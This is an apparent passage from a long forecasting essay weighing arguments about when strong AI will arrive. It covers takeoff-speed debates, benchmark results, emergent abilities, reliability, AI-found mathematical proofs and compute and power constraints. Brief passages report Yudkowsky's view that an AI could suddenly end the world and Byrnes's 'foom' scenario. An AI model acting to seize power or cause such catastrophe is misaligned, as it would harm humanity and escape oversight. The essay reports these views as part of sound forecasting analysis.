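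Christiano accepts that there is a feedback loop but expects it to build up gradually. He suggested that once AI makes the whole field move twice as fast, the next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. If the pattern continued, all the later doublings would fit within a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never exceeds 12 months), although none would be more than twice as quick as the one before. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore treats an "intelligence explosion" as not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look much like one. It also notes that feedback loops are common and rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate events. METR's November estimate suggests that this loop has begun but does not show how far it will go.

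### What Yudkowsky and Christiano would accept as evidence

Christiano expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so people would see something extraordinary happening well before the most extreme change. He reasons that anyone who can build a technology could usually have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing machine would still change the world a great deal. In 2022 he still gave a 30% chance to a sudden takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.

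Yudkowsky expects the economy to keep growing at its usual rate until an AI suddenly ends the world. He argues that having most of the pieces of a technology doesn't produce a proportionate share of its effects. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have built nothing like a spaceship. He takes this to show that a small change in design can open up many abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

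Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left simple improvements unused. Companies, he said, are trying to make AI useful, and if a simple change made a product ten times better, someone would already have made that change. Yudkowsky answered that evolution produced general ability without selecting for it, so it must be there to find. He added that big advances often come from areas where few people are investing, as with the first nuclear reactor, which took up a small part of all military research.

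Christiano's argument has grown stronger since 2021, because many well-funded companies now compete at the front of AI research, so each has fewer easy gains left to find. A jump could still come from a different method that most of them are ignoring.

Yudkowsky's view is hard to test in advance because it predicts an ordinary world until just before the jump. He also expects regulators to keep useful but imperfect AI out of much of the economy, so even smooth technical progress might not show up in economic output. Christiano complained that such a view earns no credit for surprising events it didn't predict. Yudkowsky named some events that would favour Christiano, including the world economy doubling in four years, $10 trillion being spent on training one AI model, and average programmers earning $10 million a year. None of these has happened, but both men would expect that if strong AI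 is still some way off, so this is little evidence for either view.

Christiano said he would be surprised by products worth $100 billion a year appearing out of nowhere. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one concrete test, described in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of being able to win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He also thought the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proof.

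In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both reached the gold threshold of 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) records that both solved every problem except the sixth, which was the hardest. Christiano had put the chance of solving the hardest problem at 4%, so the outcome matched part of his view. Google's system had scored 28 a year earlier, enough for silver.

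A rise of seven points therefore settled the bet, so the medal is an example of a threshold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from other contests. AI systems had solved easy and medium problems in the year before, and by May 2025 a Google model had solved one of medium to high difficulty. Yudkowsky was right that gold would come sooner than Christiano thought, but the earlier date is little evidence about whether progress comes in jumps.

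### The dispute over emergent abilities

People have also argued over whether language models improve in jumps. When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, its score on a standard test of predicting text roughly continued the existing trend. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, replied that the smooth trend didn't show what the model would be able to do, because a slightly better prediction score didn't indicate that one model would be a toy and the next one useful.

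In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, named the phenomenon in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models across a wide range of sizes scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but those with about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more did much better.

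In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced the jumps. The answer to a sum has several digits, and if a test accepts only a perfect answer, the score stays near zero while the accuracy of each digit climbs, as in the multi-step task above. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

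Later work restored part of the original claim. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models of different sizes by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, even when scoring gave partial credit, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, and then improved steadily. Loss falls smoothly during training, but researchers found the threshold only by testing models on both sides of it.

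Partial credit solves only part of a forecaster's problem. It can give early warning by revealing progress that an all-or-nothing score hides. But someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a single wrong digit, so usefulness does jump even when the underlying improvement is gradual.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it chose not to release to the public. The model scored about 161 on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from about 153 for Opus 4.6, announced on 5 February. Earlier models had gained 15 to 16 points a year, so the rise of about eight points in two months equalled about six months of progress at the earlier rate.

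The claim of more than eight months comes from a different calculation. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' scores, one before a chosen break and one after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Two months at the new rate therefore equal about 8.6 months of progress at the old rate. With the break one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the slope rose by a factor of only 1.86.

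The steeper slope depends heavily on a single model, Mythos Preview, and on when Anthropic announced it. If the model had appeared two months later with the same score, the eight-point gain over Opus 4.6 would have taken four months, a slope of about 24 points a year. If it had appeared a month earlier, the slope would have been about 96 points a year.

By AI Impacts' definition, this was a small discontinuity, equal to at most about seven months of progress. A jump of ten years at the old rate would have required a score above 300. Measuring jumps in years of progress is a strict standard for a field that moves this fast, but even a gain of 8.6 months is far smaller than the discontinuities in Grace's list.

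Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved and credited the gain to human research, with no significant help from AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspected that it came from a larger or better first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Either cause could produce a one-time gain, after which progress continues at the old speed. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive jump, although at least one older model's score on his chart doesn't match the published figure.

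Mythos Preview showed that a level of ability existed by a certain date, but later models would have to stay on the steeper line to establish a new rate of progress. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, fell on the old line, though Mythos Preview had probably arrived too late to help build it. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. At 67 points a year, Anthropic's best score would have risen another 22 points by August, when the AI Futures Project still put growth in Epoch AI's own index at 15 points a year.

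## The argument that current methods lack abilities strong AI needs

A sceptic can accept that AI is improving fast, whether exponentially or in sudden jumps, and still expect strong AI to arrive late, because there may be a long way to go. Steve Newman, a software engineer who co-founded the company behind what became Google Docs, made this point by comparing AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific in *AI is Racing Forward*, a late 2024 essay on his blog, Second Thoughts. These sceptics think that today's systems lack abilities strong AI needs, and that more progress of the present sort won't supply them.

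### Why early successes can mislead

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the common mistake of assuming that every improvement in a program is a step along a single path to human intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get nearer to the moon, but it can't climb past the treetop, and you couldn't predict that limit from how fast it climbs.

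Chess is the usual example of a problem that turned out not to need general intelligence. In the early days of computing, people assumed that a machine would have to master thinking to play well, since the only good players were human. Programmers then built strong chess programs that searched through possible moves and could do nothing else. Newman argues in *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023) that each time AI solves a problem, people see why it didn't need general intelligence, and so they add to what they think strong AI must do. Before GPT-4, he writes, almost anyone would have said that a top score in an advanced school biology exam took substantial reasoning. GPT-4 got one with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge.

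Newman also thinks that people discover the difficulties of such problems only one at a time. A car that can't stay in its lane never drives far enough to meet windblown rubbish, and a car that can't cope with rubbish never drives far enough to meet many fire crews. He knew of nobody who predicted that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2023, sixteen years after a US government contest produced promising results, he judged that self-driving cars were still not ready for general use. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers without a driver, so the problem was much larger than it looked in 2007 but not endless.

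Newman's lesson has a weakness. If every solved problem turns out not to have needed general intelligence, no success can ever count as evidence that strong AI is close. Sceptics can avoid this only by naming the missing abilities in advance, as Newman did in 2024 when he listed jobs that nobody could yet hand to an AI. These included managing a room of eight-year-olds, writing a tightly plotted novel and fixing a team that performs badly. A reader commented on the essay that some of these jobs mainly require access, such as cameras in the classroom or the team's messages, rather than a more intelligent machine.

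The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained that evolution had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it. This observation, now called Moravec's paradox, concerns the order in which machines will acquire abilities, not how long it will take them to acquire them all. Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

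*Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, a 2021 paper by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, draws on Dreyfus and Moravec and traces overconfident predictions to four mistaken assumptions. The first two are the first-step fallacy and the belief that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. The third comes from misleading names. When a program beats the human score on a benchmark called "reading comprehension", headlines announce that computers read better than people, although the program may only pick out the phrase that answers a question. The fourth is that intelligence is entirely in the brain, so a program without a body could have all of it. Her objection to this last assumption matters less for forecasts of strong AI, which concern only what a system can do.

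### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the most important missing ability is learning on the job. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that people are useful at work mainly because they pick up context, notice their mistakes and adjust. A language model can't improve this way because its weights normally stay fixed after release. Patel compared correcting a model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try to play, writing down what went wrong, and sending the student away. The next student, a complete beginner, then has to play from those notes.

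Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person. In December 2025 he wrote that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He pointed out that AI companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using web browsers and spreadsheets, which would make little sense if models were about to be able to learn those skills as people do.

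Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, thinks the weakness lies in how models generalise. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, he described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the field, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second to have the better career, and thought models were like the first, but even more so. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

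François Chollet, a former Google researcher, has turned this complaint into a test. His ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts an AI into simple games without instructions, so it has to discover the goal by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 environments, and no leading model scored as much as 1%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it knew, using software written by hand for that purpose, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

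To score each level, the testers divide the number of moves a good human beginner needed by the number the AI needed and square the result, so a model that takes twice as many moves as the human gets a quarter of the marks. In April Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

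Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, and in July its successor GPT-5.6 reached 7.8%, a result that Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called both scandalously good and scandalously bad. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for that model, which OpenAI had released by early September. This score could mean that the model finished every level with about 26% more moves than the human standard, or that it matched people on most levels and failed the rest.

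By Chollet's standard, this is real progress on learning in new situations. The run cost $26,000, and the set-up let the model carry forward notes it selected, which may account for part of the gain. Those notes also weaken Patel's saxophone comparison, since a system with fixed weights apparently made substantial progress by using them. But a puzzle game has few rules compared with what an employee learns over months about a firm's customers and habits, and the test doesn't measure learning on that scale.

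### Understanding the physical world

Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025 to found the start-up AMI, considers language models a dead end for human-level intelligence. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he thinks they lack lasting memory, grounding in physical reality and any way to learn from new experience. His alternative is a "world model", a system that learns how the world works by observing it and can predict the results of an action. It would predict a compressed description of what comes next, without unimportant details, rather than every word or pixel. A robot running an early version from Meta moved unfamiliar objects on command.

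Some researchers think a language model can form a world model without being designed to. A July 2026 Transformer article, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes two experiments with opposite results. In 2022 researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. Later researchers trained models to give almost perfect driving directions for New York, but the map they recovered from inside the models was full of impossible routes. A model can evidently predict well with either an accurate world model or a badly flawed one, and its test scores may not show which it has.

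LeCun restated his view two days after the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he pointed out that nobody has built a "level-5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training. One critic answered that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of experience of the world. That is fair, but 17 years is roughly 100,000 waking hours, and LeCun was comparing the teenager's learning with billions of hours of driving data. Another critic pointed to the driverless cars already taking customers.

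Most forecasters don't require strong AI to drive or control a robot, so LeCun's examples matter to them mainly as evidence that current methods need far more experience than people do. Needing so much experience would hold back AI in office work where examples are scarce, such as a negotiation that a firm conducts once in ten years. A system that learns inefficiently can still become very good at programming, where examples are plentiful and practice takes few resources.

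### Reliability

Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, ran Tesla's self-driving work for five years and learned there to expect a "march of nines". In his view, raising a system's success rate from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and each further nine takes the same amount again. In October 2025 he said on Patel's podcast that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "just don't work", and that making them work would take about a decade.

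Andrej Karpathy changed his mind within weeks. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* describes how he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% of it in December. He thought that agents had crossed a threshold of coherence that month, but they still made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and seldom asked for clarification. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* quoted him as saying that they needed human direction, judgement and taste.

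In May Karpathy joined the Anthropic team that carries out the first stage of training, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). Most recently, in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he said that most professionals still see only a modest benefit, while a small group sees "the curve going vertical". He now has a stake in that progress, but he changed his mind five months before he joined Anthropic. The change concerned programming, where an agent can run its code and see whether it works.

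*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, gives the most direct measurement of reliability on easy tasks. It collects 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, and the best scored 92%.

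Much of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row, since a model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would manage that only 89% of the time. The test also can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June. The high single-try scores in November suggest that newer models quickly overcame many of those failures. However, visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less with it than with text, much as Moravec would have expected.

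*EarthRecord* (2026) provides similar evidence from a test on satellite images. It asked each model 226 questions three times, and each of the six leading models answered between 11 and 28 of them correctly on some passes but not others. These inconsistent results were about three times as common on questions that required mapping as on those a model could compute from recorded data. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 193 questions, wrong every time on 20 and inconsistent on 13, so repeating each question and taking the majority answer would have fixed only some of its errors.

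An unreliable system is easier to use if it can predict when it is likely to fail. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unproved mathematical statements and estimate its chance of settling each. The estimates were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. The experiment is narrow, because the model picked the problems itself and several had similar proofs. Still, a user who must decide whether to trust an unchecked answer needs an accurate probability, which a ranking does not provide.

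### Work that is hard to check

Much of the recent improvement in reasoning and coding comes from training by trial and error. A company gives the model problems with clear right answers, a program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method needs a checker, and most work doesn't have one. A lawyer may not learn for years, if ever, whether a contract was well drafted. Newman observed in 2024 that people test AI on passing the bar exam and not on practising law, and that tasks which are easy to mark are also the easiest to train on. On this argument, AI should become superb at checkable work but remain mediocre at the rest, and benchmarks make it look close to strong AI because they consist of checkable work.

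Mathematics is the best place to examine this argument. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September and released hundreds of other solutions in October. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035.

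These results refute the strong sceptical claim that language models can only recombine what they have read and so can't do original work at the highest level. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution seemed to require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis amazing, but denied that it meant AGI had arrived and doubted that the success would carry over to other fields. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he argued that a brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months. He also argued that the AI relied on Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and that medicine and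 business have nothing comparable. He likened the result to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue computer over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which didn't carry over to much else.

Marcus makes a sound point about checking, but his account of Claude's part is less convincing. Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right starting point, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and contributed ideas that astonished him (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus also objected to the proof's length, about 250,000 pages, but a version of 76,000 lines appeared within days and passed the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's computer checks. The comparison with Deep Blue also fails in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general system that people also use to write programs and letters.

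The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight, which a text that nobody has understood can't do. If they are right about what mathematics is for, AI has done less for mathematicians than the headlines suggest, but it is no less able to find the proof.

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that current methods work best on tasks that people can test, and thinks this is reason enough for alarm. He wrote that they should make AI very good at anything testable, including "make AI better at making AI". A company can measure whether a change to its training recipe produces a better model, so AI research may be among the next kinds of work to be automated. But a company can only measure improvement on the tests it has. If nobody knows how to test for the missing abilities, an automated researcher could raise scores on every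 benchmark without producing those abilities.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, took the opposite view of what the proof implies for other work. He wrote that AI has now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major field, and that a lack of specialist knowledge, context and know-how, not raw intelligence, held it back elsewhere (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*). His list is close to Patel's, since employees learn context and know-how on the job, but Wang treats these as details to fill in, while Patel considers them the hardest part.

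### How long a missing idea would take

Many AI researchers agree that current methods are missing something. In a survey of 475 researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (cited in Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). They answered before the results of 2026. The question was also only about scaling, so someone who expects the missing idea to arrive in 2027 would give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2070.

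AI companies don't rely on scaling alone either. OpenAI's o1 model, which could sustain a long chain of reasoning, came from a new training method in 2024. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still needed, but he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Sutskever describes the period since 2025 as a return to "the age of research", with far bigger computers than before.

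Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that strong AI need not be far away even if current methods aren't enough. It estimates the wait for the next big idea using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted a number of years has an even chance of lasting as many again. If the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a* / (*a* + *t*). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, and modern deep learning is sixteen.

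| Size of the breakthrough needed | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| As big as deep learning | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander stresses the 25% column, which shows that even someone convinced that strong AI needs a new method can't dismiss its arrival in the next few years. He is right about that, but the middle column falls well after the dates that company leaders give, and would support a sceptic who expects strong AI around 2040. The rule also covers only one breakthrough, and his list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010.

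He gives reasons to expect a shorter wait. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously, and AI may soon add to their number. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up the computing power, which they now have. He also expects companies to keep scaling language models while that works and, once it stops, to try the alternatives they already have, so that progress resumes after a few months of confusion. That last step assumes that the missing idea is among those alternatives. If it isn't, more computing power will help researchers test ideas but won't guarantee a good one.

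A missing idea could also make strong AI arrive more abruptly. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and that a system built on it would need "frighteningly little" computing power to train. He takes the human brain as proof that this core exists. On his view, charts of today's models could show little sign of strong AI until shortly before it appeared.

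The models that lack the ability might make the discovery themselves. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that a scaled-up language model doesn't need to learn continually if it can invent a way to do so, "because it's a researcher". He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks language models will find it too hard to move beyond the methods that produced them.

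## The argument that progress will slow as its inputs run short

Even if today's methods lack nothing important, strong AI could be decades away, because progress may depend on resources that companies can't keep multiplying. The main one is computing power, or "compute", which companies use to train models, test new ideas and run finished models for customers. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to *The 2030 Compute Landscape* (Heffernan, 2026). Companies will struggle to find the money, chips and electricity to sustain that growth for many more years.

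### Equal gains from equal multiples

Models improve with compute in a regular way, which researchers call a scaling law. Each time a company multiplies the compute by ten, the model gains roughly the same amount. As a formula:

capability = a + b · log(compute)

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. The logarithm is to base 10, so it goes up by 1 whenever compute goes up tenfold. Capability means a score on a scale such as the ECI. If *b* is 10 points, the yearly gain depends on the growth of compute like this:

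| Compute multiplies each year by | Points gained each year | Years to gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 11.4 |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing. Heffernan reports that chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so a company with a flat budget could still buy about 1.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. If yearly compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold, the yearly gain would shrink to about 29% of what it was (log 1.5 ÷ log 4). A year's worth of improvement at the old rate would then take nearly three and a half years.

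This is consistent with the exponential charts, because a time horizon that grows exponentially and an index that rises steadily can describe the same progress. Both depend on exponential growth in compute.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower compute growth would affect METR's trend. They assumed that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithms improve at a rate set by the compute spent on experiments. Time horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so in this model their growth rates are proportional. If compute growth halves (from fourfold a year to twofold, for example), so does the growth of the time horizon. In OpenAI's plans, as reported in 2025, spending growth slows from about 2028. An AI that succeeds half the time on month-long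 tasks would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

To check the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family share a training method. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. The gains shrank slightly among the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

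The size of the slowdown depends heavily on whether better algorithms require more compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress makes each unit of compute about 3.5 times as useful every year. If that continued while compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, their combined growth would fall from 14-fold to 5.25-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the yearly gain would be 63% of its old level, rather than 29%. Algorithms might also keep improving if AI systems took over the research, a possibility the model excludes by assumption.

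Events since then suggest that compute isn't the only thing that sets the pace of progress. Redwood Research found that time horizons were doubling about every three months in 2026, even counting only models that worked cheaply, compared with every seven months in the period Whitfill and colleagues studied. Compute growth did not speed up to match. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

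### Toby Ord on the returns to scale

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has made the most detailed case that these returns are poor. Under the scaling laws OpenAI published in 2020, halving a model's prediction error took about a million times as much compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a February 2026 exchange with readers, Ord wrote that gains have been steady but can't last because they come from exponentially growing inputs. He added that the growth in inputs may be hiding fundamental weaknesses in how models learn.

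Until 2024, companies mostly scaled up pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that this scaling stalled, and that companies turned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, which suits work that can be checked) and to letting models reason for longer before they answer. Longer reasoning takes more inference compute, which is the compute used to run a finished model.

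In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare the gains from more inference compute with those from more reinforcement learning compute. On a mathematics contest for strong school pupils, 100 times as much inference compute raised a model's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. Combining this with other researchers' estimates of how inference compares with pre-training, Ord concluded that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

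At first, companies could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they had used so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once it takes as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025 and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. In October 2025 he expected perhaps one more jump before further gains required much more compute. Companies could still have models reason for longer, but they would have to pay for it each time someone used the model.

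In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) pointed out that the OpenAI charts had few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. Another reinforcement learning method, at a smaller scale, had given more than twice the improvement for the same increase in compute. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs, and its methods have probably become more efficient since.

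Evidence from the year since October 2025 counts against the near-term part of Ord's argument. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still saw no slowdown in the ECI, and the largest mathematical results came after that. His broader point still holds, because companies achieved all this while increasing their compute several-fold. In August 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI, which among other things would at least double the rate of scientific progress, was 2038, but that he couldn't rule it out within nine months.

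### Money, chips and electricity

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips, power and cooling, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Is Compute the New Oil?*. By late October, these four and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, by a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they are spending more than their businesses bring in.

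If the four companies' spending kept growing at this year's rate, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of what the US economy now produces in a year. AI developers' spending is growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. That is about fourfold growth a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Two more years at that pace would take Anthropic's spending to $640 billion, almost as much as the four companies now spend together, and only enormous growth in revenue could pay for it.

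Compute growth could slow before the money runs out. Investors want to know what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next, and each generation takes longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in 2025, estimated that a company needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre, and four to five years to get a new chip factory running. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year of waiting, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from 2030 to about 2035. Companies can sometimes build much faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

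The supply of chips sets a firmer limit on training. If the world's AI computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year and the largest training run grows fivefold, the run's share of the total doubles every year. A run that used 2% of the world's AI computing power in 2026 would need 64% of it by 2031. Paying customers also want those chips. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Between August and October, Amazon's cloud business raised its hourly price for a chip that went on sale in 2022 from $5.19 to $5.97. Newer chips offer some relief because they are better suited to running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

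Electricity may become the tightest limit. Heffernan expects the leading AI system of 2030 to need nine gigawatts, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026) describes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that access to power, not chips, could be the limit by then.

TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* compares growth rates rather than amounts, so its headline figure is less alarming than it appears. Data centres' demand for power has grown 19% a year since 2000, while the US grid has grown about 2%. Data centres used 5% of grid capacity in 2025 and at those rates would use about 11% in 2030. The country could probably supply that, though not always where and when companies want it. In the main European hubs, a grid connection can take seven to ten years, while a data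 centre takes about two to build, according to Entrepreneur UK's *The AI Power Problem*. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies may complete only half of their planned capacity in the near term because they lack gas turbines, workers and permits.

Growth in the size of individual data centres has already paused. Epoch AI posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* predict that nobody will open one much larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that sizes should return to trend by early 2028.

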